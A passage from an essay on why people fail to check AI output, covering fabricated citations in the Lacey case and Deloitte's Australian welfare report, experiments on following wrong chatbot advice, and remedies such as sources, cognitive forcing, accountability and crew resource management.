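| Keian Vahedy, associate at K&L Gates | Drafted the brief and checked the cases he had found himself | Copeland's citations were "true, accurate, and already cite checked" |
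| Ryan Keech, partner at K&L Gates | Gave general comments on the draft | Someone would check the citations before filing |

Each of these assumptions would have been harmless if someone else had checked the citations. Copeland was preparing for a trial set to start on the day the brief was due, and regarded his outline as preliminary notes. Vahedy used to work at Copeland's firm and knew its standards. Ellis George had agreed to finalise and file the brief, so Keech had some reason to expect a last check there, but nobody asked whether anyone had checked the citations.

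Vahedy and Keech had good reason to trust Copeland's usual research, but not the output of an AI tool, and they didn't know he had used one. Ruth, the accountant with forty clean comparisons, would be in the same position if her supplier replaced the model overnight. K&L Gates blocked its lawyers from using such tools without special training, but that couldn't stop another firm from emailing them invented cases.

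Copeland knew about the tools. He had also read the California State Bar's guidance on generative AI and understood that he had a duty to double-check any sources the AI provided. Despite this, he left the verification to colleagues who had no reason to be sceptical.

Nine of the 27 citations were bad, so looking up just five at random would have given about an 89% chance of finding at least one of the bad ones.

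Wilner didn't suspect anything at first. The brief had interested him, so he looked up some of the decisions to learn more. He couldn't find one of the cases, and a long quotation from another wasn't in the judgment. He emailed the lawyers at about four in the afternoon and asked them to check those two citations.

Two hours later the lawyers sent Wilner a new version. Copeland had supplied replacements for the two citations and Vahedy had confirmed that the replacements were accurate, but about half a dozen other AI errors remained. Keech said afterwards that he had been confident the problem was mostly limited to what Wilner had identified. The lawyers treated Wilner as though he had checked the whole brief, when he had looked up only some of its citations. Two serious errors in a small sample should have made them more suspicious of the rest.

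The lawyers did not check every citation until Wilner ordered them to explain themselves under oath. They finished within three days, and all three lawyers produced almost the same list of corrections. Wilner made the two firms pay $31,100 and wrote that he had nearly put the invented cases into a judicial order. Other lawyers might then have cited them on his authority.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

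In Australia, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired Deloitte, a large consulting firm, to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the system it uses to automate penalties for people on welfare. The contract was worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive, a news site for finance executives. Deloitte was supposed to provide independent assurance that the system followed the law and the department's own rules.

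Six footnotes in the final report, dated 4 July 2025, cited exact pages of a book on welfare law that does not exist. The report attributed the book to Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the University of Sydney. Other footnotes cited articles that nobody could find. The report also quoted a judge, whose name it misspelled, from paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that has no such paragraphs. An earlier summary, Deloitte's *Statement of Assurance* (2025), cited the same book as an example of the academic literature the firm had reviewed.

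Someone at the department had looked at the footnotes before Deloitte delivered the report. Emails that DEWR later released under freedom of information law include a message of 1 July listing "formatting issues". Nine of its twelve points concern broken links. Three of these links led to missing pages, and most of the others had a stray space in the address. This check could hardly have found the invented book, because that footnote had no link. A person who clicks on every link in a report may feel that she has checked its references, though she has tested only those with web addresses.

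The department put the report on its website on 14 August, according to the news site Region. Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the same university as Crawford, read a passage that cited the book. Paoli (2025) recounts in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* that he knew at once something was wrong, because he had never heard of the book and it was outside Crawford's field. He alerted the media. Most readers would have seen an ordinary footnote with a plausible title and a real publisher.

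On 22 August a journalist from the Australian Financial Review sent the department a list of errors, and the department asked Deloitte for an explanation the same day. In a draft press statement, Deloitte stood by the findings and said that "a few titles did not fully match the corresponding sources". An official at the department replied that she could not approve the statement but appreciated the "confirmation of accuracy in the content of the report", which had come only from Deloitte. Five days later the journalist asked about the invented quotation, and the department demanded a full check of every reference.

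The released papers include a check of this kind, which goes through both documents footnote by footnote and marks each source as accurate or in need of review. The checkers found many errors but missed others. For example, the report cites an ombudsman's investigation as number 3 of 2017, when it was number 2. The checkers flagged that mistake in three footnotes but marked the citation as accurate in two others. People can miss false references even when they know a document contains them and are looking for nothing else.

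In the corrected version, Deloitte disclosed that it had used a generative AI system, Azure OpenAI, and said that the changes did not affect the findings. It also refunded more than A$97,000. In a letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". It didn't explain which step had failed or whether anyone had assumed that a colleague had done it, so the case shows less clearly than Lacey's that checkers wrongly relied on each other. DEWR's page for the report, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), lists further corrections made on 3 February 2026.

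The findings may well be right, since Deloitte also interviewed staff and compared the system with similar ones elsewhere. Lacey's lawyers similarly argued that the invented cases mostly supported correct statements of the law. But a reader who accepts either argument is relying on the people who failed to check the references.

### "A human reviews every output"

An organisation that uses AI may try to reassure people by telling them that a human reviews every output. This statement can be true and still make errors more likely to get through, because it affects both the reviewer and the user.

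The reviewer works after the AI system and can see its answer. She has learned that the answer is usually right, and she probably has a long queue. Loafing seems most likely under these conditions. If she has 400 outputs to review in an eight-hour day, she has 72 seconds for each, and she may reasonably suppose that users will notice anything odd in an answer about their own affairs. The user learns that somebody has already reviewed the answer. He cannot tell how carefully, and checking it again may seem a waste of time.

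Suppose that 5% of a system's answers are wrong and users catch half of the errors, so 2.5% of answers stay wrong. The organisation then adds a reviewer who catches 30% of the errors, and users stop checking once it tells them about her. Now 3.5% of answers stay wrong. When users stop checking, adding a reviewer helps only if she catches more errors than they did.

The circuit-board and chemical-plant experiments show that reviewers can miss more after a reliable first inspection, but Cymek's experiments show that they don't always. On the user's side, people in Zhu and colleagues' study were somewhat less inclined to want a second opinion if a label said that a clinician would verify the results. None of these experiments tested the sentence itself, so we can only guess how much it changes anyone's checking.

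Its effect presumably also depends on what people take "reviews" to mean. At the accountant's firm, the partner might review the accounts by comparing this year's totals with last year's. That would have caught the threefold increase that Joan ignored, but not two invoices for the director's holiday in an otherwise normal year. An accountant who knew this would open the invoices herself.

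## When the machine itself is taken for the expert

So far the specialist, a professional body or a partner at her firm has vouched for the accountant's figure. Now suppose that nobody does, and she asks the AI system whether her client can deduct the cost of a trip to a trade fair in Lyon. Within seconds she has four tidy paragraphs that cite a rule, apply it to the trip and conclude that he can. The reply reads as if a competent colleague had written it, and it may reassure her as much as the specialist did, even though it contains no assurance that she can rely on it.

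### How an answer can reassure

Daily Maverick's *Don’t let a chatbot’s confidence trick you into taking financial risks* (2026), a commentary by a finance professor, describes Suzy, a recent retiree of 63 who asks a chatbot when to start claiming social security. The answer is calm, confident and well organised, so she follows it and never calls a financial planner. It may have ignored her spouse's poor health, which can reverse the advice, but she might not discover this for years. The professor thinks obvious mistakes are safer than fluent ones because people who notice a mistake ask someone else.

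Fluent prose is much weaker evidence of competence in a chatbot than in a person, and so is speed. HotHardware's *The Confidence Trap* reports an experiment by Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming in which participants watched people or AI systems make decisions, and judged both to be more confident when they answered quickly. That is a fair guess about a person, who usually hesitates over a hard question, but a chatbot's speed also depends on things like the length of its reply and how busy the servers are.

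Chatbots also answer nearly everything. Suppose a tax adviser is asked 100 questions. She gets 80 right, says she doesn't know the answer to 15, and gets 5 wrong, so she is right on 94% of the questions she answers. An AI system that can answer the same 80 questions, but replies to all 100, is right only 80% of the time. A client used to advisers who sometimes say "I don't know" will therefore expect too much of the system's answers.

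Some users also wrongly assume that a regulator oversees what AI tools tell them. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a British regulator, surveyed people aged 18 to 40 who had investments or were considering them. According to LBC's *Brits using AI to help them invest 'may not be protected'*, 44% believed that the FCA regulates financial information generated by AI, which it doesn't. Although 86% said they understood the need to check an AI tool's sources, 38% thought it was fine to base an investment decision on AI-generated information alone.

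### Following a wrong answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested what people do when a confident answer is wrong. Across three experiments, they gave 1,372 people puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10p, but it costs 5p.

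In the first experiment, 121 people answered seven puzzles alone, while 238 others could consult a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others. It gave a short explanation each time.

Participants consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they gave its answer 93% of the time if it was right and 80% if it was wrong. People working alone solved 46% of the puzzles. People with access to the chatbot solved 71% when it was right and 32% when it was wrong. Those two figures include puzzles on which they didn't consult it.

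Shaw and Nave planted these errors, and the other researchers who tested wrong advice from AI either did the same or picked questions that a model would get wrong. Their experiments therefore measure how often people follow a wrong answer, and can't show how often current models give one.

The 80% also overstates how far the chatbot misled people. Its wrong answers were the ones that people tend to give anyway, and participants working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 14 points overall. Assuming the chatbot had no effect on puzzles where people didn't consult it, the whole drop came from the 53% where they did, and accuracy on those fell by about 27 points. That effect is still large, since it means roughly 27 of every 100 consultations that produced a wrong answer led someone to miss a puzzle they would otherwise have got right.

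Having the chatbot also made people more confident. Their average confidence rating was 77%, compared with 65% for those working alone, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. People who happened to receive more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit cut their accuracy without the chatbot from 47% to 33%, but didn't make them noticeably more likely to follow wrong advice (72% compared with 75%). It mattered more after people had rejected the advice, when only about a third of them reached the right answer. Some may have run out of time, which counted as a wrong answer.

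In the third experiment, with 450 people, half of the participants received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the other half. They were also slightly more likely to accept right advice, so they hadn't just become suspicious of all advice. But most of them still followed wrong advice. Without the chatbot, money and feedback raised accuracy from 42% to 64%. When the chatbot was wrong, they raised it from 31% to 46%. Wrong advice therefore lowered accuracy by about 12 points in the unpaid group and about 19 in the paid group. Because participants received the payments and feedback together, the experiment can't show which of them helped.

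Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own intuition and reasoning. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task, for example to a calculator, but keeps thinking about it. The distinction is useful, but their experiments don't measure it well. Across the three experiments, people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong gave its answer 73% of the time, and Shaw and Nave counted every such case as surrender. Some of those people may have thought hard about the puzzle and found the explanation convincing, and others may have decided on 10p before they asked.

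### The disappearance of "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave looked only at whether answers were right or wrong. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied whether people were willing to leave a question unanswered, in five experiments with 3,132 participants. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. People rarely write about such details online, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got nearly all the questions wrong.

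In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, and those who could consult the model declined 6% of the time. The model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with saved wrong answers. This time the share fell from 44% to 3%. (They counted blanks and random typing as "I don't know", but not hesitant guesses such as "green?".)

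The last three experiments also tested whether money would make people more careful. Some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost if they declined to answer.

| How the AI's answer appeared | Money at stake | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Right without AI | Right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On request | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
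| On request | Yes, mentioned once | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| On request | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| On request | Yes, with a reminder at every question | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Automatically | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Automatically | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Across the conditions with no money at stake, accuracy fell from 27.5% without AI to 9.2% with it. Some people must have given up an answer they knew or could have guessed. If they had used the AI only to fill gaps in their knowledge, wrong answers would have replaced "I don't know" without reducing the number of right answers.

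Money helped only a little. Under the payment rule, people who saw a reminder at every question would have lost about 3 cents over the six questions without AI and about 36 cents with AI.

Under that rule, people should expect to gain by answering only if they are more than 50% likely to be right. In the one experiment that measured confidence, people with money at stake rated theirs at 38 out of 100 without AI and 74 with it. Their willingness to answer with AI made sense given how confident they were, but they were too confident.

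Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't have been sensible delegation, because the AI was nearly always wrong. But the participants didn't know that, and nobody told them after each question whether they had been right. Someone whose chatbot had always been reliable about films had some reason to believe it about a uniform. Like Ines with her client's foreign branch, they may have applied good evidence about plots and actors to a quite different kind of question.

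The effect might be smaller with other questions or a better model. The researchers also tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three often got the easier ones right but failed on the hardest. Nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers disappear as completely when the AI is usually right. If they do, this would often be harmless.

### An adviser that keeps being wrong

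People who use the same system every day have more chances to learn how good it is. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* by Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics and probability, and said how sure they were. They then discussed five of the questions with the same AI assistant, which had instructions to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could.

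In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how many participants it persuaded in the fifth conversation.

| Participants and feedback | Assistant always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure of their answer, feedback after each conversation | 95% | 80% | 61% |
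| Unsure of their answer, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Sure of a right answer, feedback | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Sure of a right answer, no feedback | 38% | not tested | 48% |

With feedback, people followed an assistant much less if it had kept being wrong. Without feedback, its record made no detectable difference, even to people who had started out right and about 95% sure of it. (The gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance.)

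The result without feedback is less damning than it looks. Each participant was confident about all four of the earlier questions but right about only two. The assistant that was always right and the one that was always wrong would each have agreed with them twice and contradicted them twice. Unless participants could find a flaw in the arguments, the two assistants would have looked much the same to them.

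Participants sometimes found the false arguments less convincing. In one experiment without feedback, the assistant won 81% of the early disagreements when it argued for the truth and 48% when it argued for a falsehood. But the people who had resisted some of its false arguments were no more sceptical of it in the last conversation. They apparently judged each argument separately and didn't keep track of the assistant's record.

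In a final experiment, Jones and colleagues compared the AI with human advisers and gave everyone feedback. By the end, participants agreed with the AI in 83% of conversations and with a human in 65%. These figures include conversations in which the adviser had agreed with them from the start. In the last conversation, where adviser and participant always disagreed, an AI with a perfect record persuaded 90% of people, while a human with the same record persuaded 51%.

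The humans were other participants with no special knowledge of physics, and they often had to defend an answer they had themselves rejected. The comparison therefore shows that the AI was more persuasive than a random stranger, which isn't surprising, but not how it would compare with a physicist. The AI's messages were also about four times as long as the humans'.

### People who would rather ask a person

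Jones and colleagues didn't tell participants whether their adviser was human. People who dislike AI might resist its advice if they knew where it came from.

A team led by Andreas Kappes at City St George's, University of London, tested this in three experiments with more than 1,250 people. According to *ロンドン大学シティ研究*, a Japanese news summary on HeadTopics, participants first said whether they would prefer advice from a person or an AI. They then made an investment decision with real money at stake, received advice from one or the other at random, and could change their decision. Most preferred human advice, especially those who distrusted AI. But participants, including those who distrusted AI, moved about as far towards the AI's advice as towards a person's.

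The researchers compare this to learning styles, according to Ракурс's *Неприязнь до штучного інтелекту не зменшує його впливу на людей*, a Ukrainian news report. Someone may prefer watching videos but learn better from a text. Similarly, distrust may affect whom people ask but not what they do with the answer. The cross-cultural study of moral advice that Everett and colleagues describe had much the same result.

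In Shaw and Nave's study, by contrast, participants who had said they trusted AI were much more likely to follow a wrong answer, even among those who chose to consult it. Perhaps the tasks explain the difference, since a sceptic can show that the ball doesn't cost 10p, but few people can show that an investment tip is bad before the results come in.

The American Marketing Association's *When consumers prefer human advice over AI and what policymakers should know* describes a meta-analysis, a study that pools earlier results, comparing responses to human and AI advice. People generally preferred human advice when they had to act on it, but rated AI advice about as highly when they only had to evaluate it.

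In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants chose between two imaginary index funds, one of which was strictly better. The experiment involved 3,700 people, according to University of Bayreuth's *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026). A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people who chose it by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. Human advisers with a financial incentive to persuade had significantly less effect.

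The chatbot was just as influential when participants read that a bank provided it and had an interest in their choice. Goldman thought an expert's interests were among the things a layperson could best judge, but participants seem to have made no use of this disclosure.

### What the label "AI" does

Researchers can also test whether people defer to AI as such by changing only the stated author of a text. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) showed people health information written by either a professional or a language model, and labelled some of it falsely. The 142 survey participants trusted the model's texts more than the professionals'. But they also trusted a text more if it was labelled as a human professional's, whoever had written it. A laboratory study with 40 people had similar results.

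The model's text was more convincing, but telling readers that a model had written it made it less so. PsyPost's *People trust human nurses more than AI* reports a related experiment in which people found a human nurse more credible than AI sources, but whether the advice seemed intuitively right mattered at least as much.

Other researchers have found no effect of labels. Hedrih's *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings* describes a German experiment in which 774 people read short texts about nutrition. A note saying that ChatGPT had written the text made no significant difference to how far they trusted it. This is probably because many readers didn't notice the note, since 59% of those shown it said afterwards that the text hadn't named a source.

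### Authority, saved effort or good sense

Experiments on labels suggest that telling people an answer came from an AI has no effect or makes them trust it less. If people followed AI because of its status, the label should make them follow it more. Jones and colleagues also told some participants only that "the LLM Assistant" had chosen a particular answer. This persuaded 17% of people in the last round, compared with 42% for a conversation. People who defer to an authority shouldn't need the arguments. However, the instructions called the assistant "experimental", which may have lowered its standing.

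People may defer more to an AI that sounds like an expert, even if they don't respect it for being an AI. Researchers could test this by giving participants the same facts and arguments in two versions, one in polished paragraphs and the other in the halting style of a nervous student. If people followed the polished version more often, the difference would be due to the style.

Saving effort explains some of the puzzle results well. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who enjoy thinking hard consulted the chatbot less, and in the third, participants rejected more wrong advice when they had financial incentives and feedback. It explains the film questions less well, because people can't work out the colour of a uniform they never noticed. It also doesn't explain why bare hints did so badly, since a one-line hint takes less effort to follow than a conversation. A better test would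 put a still from the film one click away. If people didn't click even when a mistake would cost them money, saving effort could hardly be the reason.

The simplest explanation is that chatbots are usually right and people have noticed. Following a chatbot can improve people's results even if it is much less accurate than today's systems. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half the time, but people who had it still solved about 51% of the puzzles, compared with 46% for people working alone. If they had followed it at the same rates regardless of its accuracy, a chatbot that was right only 36% of the time would have been enough for them to match people working alone. The paid group, however, gained nothing from the chatbot because they were better at the puzzles to begin with. They solved about 63% with it and 64% without it.

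Participants who got feedback followed an adviser less once they saw it fail, as good sense also predicts, but they didn't adjust enough. An adviser that is right nine times in ten would get four answers in a row wrong only once in 10,000 sets of four, so participants who had watched an assistant fail four times had excellent reason to think it was worse than usual. Yet 61% of those who were unsure of their answer still switched to the assistant's, when Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance. The people who chose the worse index fund are even harder to defend, because they could compare the two funds themselves.

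People can defer to AI too much, but they also make too little use of good advice. University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) describes research showing that easy access to high-quality suggestions doesn't guarantee better decisions. Shaw and Nave's participants ignored the chatbot on nearly half of the puzzles, although they got most of them wrong on their own.

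Researchers could measure good sense more directly by telling people truthfully how often a system is right about each kind of question. Someone who is 60% sure of her own answer should usually follow a system that is right 90% of the time and ignore one that is right 40% of the time. If people followed both equally, good sense would not explain their behaviour. The present results are consistent with people starting from a reasonable expectation that the AI is right and revising it too slowly, mostly because they seldom find out that it was wrong.

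### Whether knowing the subject protects

An accountant who asks about a trip to Lyon might be harder to mislead than Shaw and Nave's participants, because she knows far more about tax than they knew about puzzles. People who were surer of their own answers did resist more. In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, the odds that the assistant would persuade a participant fell by about a quarter for every ten points of initial confidence.

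But confidence is a poor measure of knowledge. The same participants were often just as sure of wrong answers, and their confidence would have made them just as likely to keep those. Shaw and Nave found that people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less affected by wrong advice. Such a test comes closer to measuring ability, but it doesn't measure knowledge of a subject.

Doctors would be a better test, since many of them now use AI in work they trained for years to do. Shaw and Nave cite a 2025 study of doctors who perform colonoscopies. The study, by Budzyń and colleagues, raised the concern that doctors who regularly use AI get worse at finding problems without it. It was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time. It also looked at how well doctors worked without AI, not whether they notice when the AI is wrong.

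To find that out, researchers would have to give doctors real cases with right or wrong AI advice, assigned at random, and compare their diagnoses with those of similar doctors who had no advice. Experiments on students and online volunteers can't settle the question, because expertise could make doctors either more or less likely to catch the AI's mistakes. A radiologist may see at once that a shadow the AI has marked as a tumour is a blood vessel. But she may also accept the mark without checking, because she has seen the same software be right a thousand times and has forty more scans to read before lunch.

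If Budzyń and colleagues' concern is right, years of using the software may also have left her less able to catch its errors.

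## What makes people check again

A hospital that wants its radiologists to keep checking the software has several options, and which of them helps depends on why people stop checking. It could remind radiologists that the software makes mistakes, in case they have stopped doubting it. It could make checking quicker, for instance by showing last year's scan beside this year's. It could also make a specific person responsible for checking and ask her to justify what she signs, or make it easier for a junior doctor to tell a senior one that something looks wrong. A reminder may not help a radiologist who already doubts the software but has forty scans to read before lunch.

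### Warnings

Many chatbots display a warning that they can make mistakes. Blanchard and colleagues reviewed 18 studies of how people use AI answers and found that general warnings like this had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one randomised trial, medical students who saw the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" took its diagnostic advice about as often as students who saw no warning. In another experiment, people who had read that AI was an unreliable source trusted it less in general, but specific false claims written by AI still influenced them about as much.

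Like the specialist's reassurance, a general warning is the same for right and wrong answers, so it doesn't help the accountant tell them apart. Most people also already know that AI makes mistakes, as the survey by Kelley and colleagues showed.

Someone who heeds the warning may simply reject more answers. Suppose a system gets 90 out of 100 figures right, and the accountant now rejects one in five at random. She would reject about 2 wrong figures along with 18 right ones.

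Warnings about particular weaknesses look more promising. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Cabrera and colleagues told people where an AI system tended to fail. People then caught more of its errors in three kinds of task. If the supplier told the accountant that its system often misreads handwritten totals, she could check the handwritten invoices and leave the rest. But somebody has to find the weaknesses first and update the warnings whenever the model changes. The supplier also has to sell the system, and its advertising may undo any doubt the warnings raise.

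### Sources and explanations

A link to a source makes it easier to check an answer you doubt. In a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues, which Blanchard and colleagues rate as the cleanest evidence so far, people relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources. Explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that an explanation can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate.

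Sources may also influence people who don't read them. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Show me the evidence* that people in an experiment of this kind clicked on a source only 22–28% of the time, and the researchers had picked good sources. Users may have judged the answers partly by the names of the websites. If so, a well-known name on a link that didn't support the answer might have reassured them just as much.

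Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when people do check. They asked 162 people to judge 15 answers each. An AI system had supplied the answers to questions about news articles on threatened animals, such as where a study took place. The researchers had made 30% of the answers wrong. One group checked them against the whole article, another against the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third against an explanation written by a language model. The published averages imply roughly these results for every 100 answers.

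| What people checked against | Wrong answers caught, out of 30 | Right answers rejected, out of 70 | Seconds per correct judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole article | 22 | 6 | 46 |
| Three paragraphs | 24 | 11 | 33 |
| An AI explanation | 12 | 1 | 25 |

Overall accuracy was between 81% and 86% in all three groups, and the differences were not statistically significant. But people who read the explanations missed 18 of the 30 wrong answers, and their overall accuracy was similar only because they rejected hardly any right ones. If a missed error costs £1,000 and a needless check £30, as in the accountant's case, the mistakes in the table would cost about £8,200 with the whole article, £6,300 with the paragraphs and £18,000 with the explanations.

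These explanations were especially likely to mislead. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer, but they had instructed that AI to justify the answer whether it was right or wrong, though it sometimes objected anyway. Participants therefore often mistook a defence of the answer for a second opinion. They also came to trust the system that produced the answers more than the other two groups did, although all three groups saw about the same share of wrong answers. A model told to argue both for and against each answer might have done less harm.

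The paragraphs also had a drawback, because people who saw only extracts rejected correct answers more often. Perhaps they did so when they couldn't find enough to confirm an answer. For answers that summarised a long passage, people who had the whole article were the most accurate, although their lead over the group with paragraphs could be due to chance.

Irons and colleagues excluded responses from people who had hardly opened the material, so their experiment shows how well people check but not how often. Warren and colleagues recorded whether their 208 participants looked at the evidence. Participants saw an AI system's verdicts on eight claims, half of them wrong, and decided each time whether to use the verdict or do more research. Two documents of evidence were available on the same screen. Only three people opened neither document, and 64% opened both for every claim.

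That is far more than the 10–28% who clicked on links in earlier studies, so putting the evidence next to the answer probably helps. But the participants had been asked to judge an AI system and had up to five minutes for each claim, and few people at work have either that instruction or that much time.

People who were given an explanation checked less, with 55–57% opening all the evidence, compared with 83% of those without one. But they weren't detectably more likely to accept wrong verdicts. Across all groups, people used the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong. Everyone had access to the evidence, so the experiment didn't measure how much that access improved their judgement. One drawback was that people chose to do more research on about a quarter of the verdicts that were right.

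### Answering before seeing the advice

In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested ways to make it harder for people to accept advice without thinking, an approach they called cognitive forcing. They asked 199 people to choose how to replace an ingredient in a meal to make it healthier, and most received suggestions from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to choose before they saw the suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked. These groups followed wrong suggestions less often than people who received the suggestion and an explanation straight away.

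People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The designs also helped people more if they enjoyed thinking hard, though such people presumably needed less help.

Following fewer wrong suggestions doesn't prove that someone has become better at spotting them. A system might be right on 80 questions in 100, while its user gets 60% right on her own. If a forced pause makes her replace a random quarter of its answers with her own, she will get 75 right, fewer than the 80 she would get by accepting everything. If the pause instead helps her replace 15 of the 20 wrong answers and only 5 of the right ones, she will get 87. She follows fewer wrong answers in both cases, so the pause would look like a success in a study that counted only those.

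Later results suggest that the first outcome is a real danger. In 2022 Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to record their own reading first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion, which might have settled the matter. Writing down an answer seems to have made them more attached to it. The extra step didn't make them take longer.

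Blanchard and colleagues describe a similar result from a 2025 study, in which Bo and colleagues gave 400 people advice from a language model on logic problems and on estimating numbers from pictures. The researchers tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of the model's least certain words, and advice that only implied the answer, so people had to work it out. Each of these reduced overreliance in at least some conditions, but they generally didn't make people better at telling good advice from bad. In some conditions, people became more confident after deciding badly. The payments and immediate feedback in Shaw and Nave's experiment worked better, because people rejected more wrong advice without rejecting more right advice.

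Answering a question before seeing the system's answer helps people check it only if they know something relevant. An accountant who first estimates a client's expenses from last year's accounts will notice if the system's figure is triple her estimate. Her client could also guess, but he would learn almost nothing from a difference between his guess and the figure.

### Holding people accountable

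Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested the effect of accountability in a study published in 2000. Students performed a simulated flying task with an automated aid that sometimes failed to report a problem and sometimes gave a wrong instruction. The researchers told some students they would have to justify either their overall performance or one aspect of it. Students accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer unreported problems and followed fewer wrong instructions. Students accountable for their speed, or for how well they kept a marker on target, did not make fewer of these errors.

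So accountability improves checking only if people have to answer for something that checking improves. An accountant whose firm counts how many returns she files each week is like the students who had to justify their speed, and she may well check less than if nobody were counting.

It's less clear that an employer can create this sense of accountability in experienced staff. In an earlier study, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that telling professional pilots they would be accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation did check it more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Some pilots also remembered seeing warning signs that had never appeared, which is a good reason to distrust people's accounts of their own checking.

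In a 2012 review of 74 studies, Kate Goddard and colleagues listed accountability, training, and giving people information rather than a recommendation as things that can reduce overreliance on automated advice. The last of these fits the results of Irons and colleagues, whose participants caught more errors when given paragraphs from the article than when given an explanation that took a side.

Accountability can also make people defensive. If the firm punishes the accountant for every wrong figure she passes but ignores the hours she wastes checking correct ones, she has reason to check everything, even when a check costs the firm more than an error could. Accountability also doesn't help if the person is unable to check, as the sub-postmasters were without Fujitsu's records.

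When two people share the job, the organisation has to say which of them checks what. Nobody did this in *Lacey*. The organisation can also hide the first person's answer from the second, as in the blinded version of Cymek's inspection experiment. This takes longer because the second person has to do the whole check themselves.

### Teaching junior crew to challenge captains

Sometimes a person notices something wrong but still gives way, as Fred Prozi did in Milgram's laboratory. Airlines have worked on this problem for more than forty years. In December 1978, a United Airlines jet circled near Portland, Oregon, for about an hour while its captain dealt with a landing-gear problem. The other two crew members mentioned the falling fuel level but never made the captain understand how urgent it was. The engines stopped, and ten people died in the crash.

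The American accident investigators recommended that airlines train captains to involve their crews in decisions and train junior crew to be more assertive. United began a programme in 1981, and airlines around the world now teach crew resource management. A junior pilot learns to get the captain's attention, state the problem, propose a specific solution and ask whether the captain agrees. If the captain ignores this, the pilot repeats it more forcefully and may eventually take control. Captains learn to ask for objections, which matters as much because people find it less embarrassing to challenge someone who has invited it.

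People need to practice speaking up, not just be told to do it. In 1996, Kimberly Smith-Jentsch and colleagues found that lectures and demonstrations changed people's attitudes toward assertiveness, but only practice with feedback made them behave more assertively in a later exercise.

In 2001, Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 evaluations of the training as a whole. Crews generally liked it, learned from it and worked together better afterwards, though their teamwork was usually tested in simulators. A 2008 meta-analysis of 16 studies by Paul O'Connor and colleagues found large effects on attitudes and behaviour. Neither review could establish that the training had reduced accidents, because airline crashes are rare and aircraft, air traffic control and maintenance improved over the same years.

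Simulator time is expensive, and attitudes tend to slip back without refresher courses. A few pilots have rejected the training outright. Junior crew also sometimes challenge a captain who is right, but this usually leads to a few seconds of explanation or, at worst, an unnecessary second approach to the runway.

In another experiment, published in 2000, Skitka and colleagues found that teaching people about overreliance on automation made them less likely to follow wrong automated instructions, but no better at noticing problems the automation had failed to report. Two-person crews missed problems and followed wrong instructions about as often as people working alone.

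An accounting firm could easily adopt the idea. If its staff always asked "Which invoices did you compare this with?" before accepting anyone's assurance, a specialist would have no reason to take the question personally.

### What courts require of lawyers

Courts have mostly dealt with unchecked AI answers by stating who has to check them. In June 2025 the High Court in London ruled on two cases of false citations together. In one, *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*, 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The solicitor had relied on research by his client, who had used AI tools. The court held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources before they use it, even if someone else did the research. By that standard, the lawyers in *Lacey* who had not used AI themselves would still have had to look up the cases.

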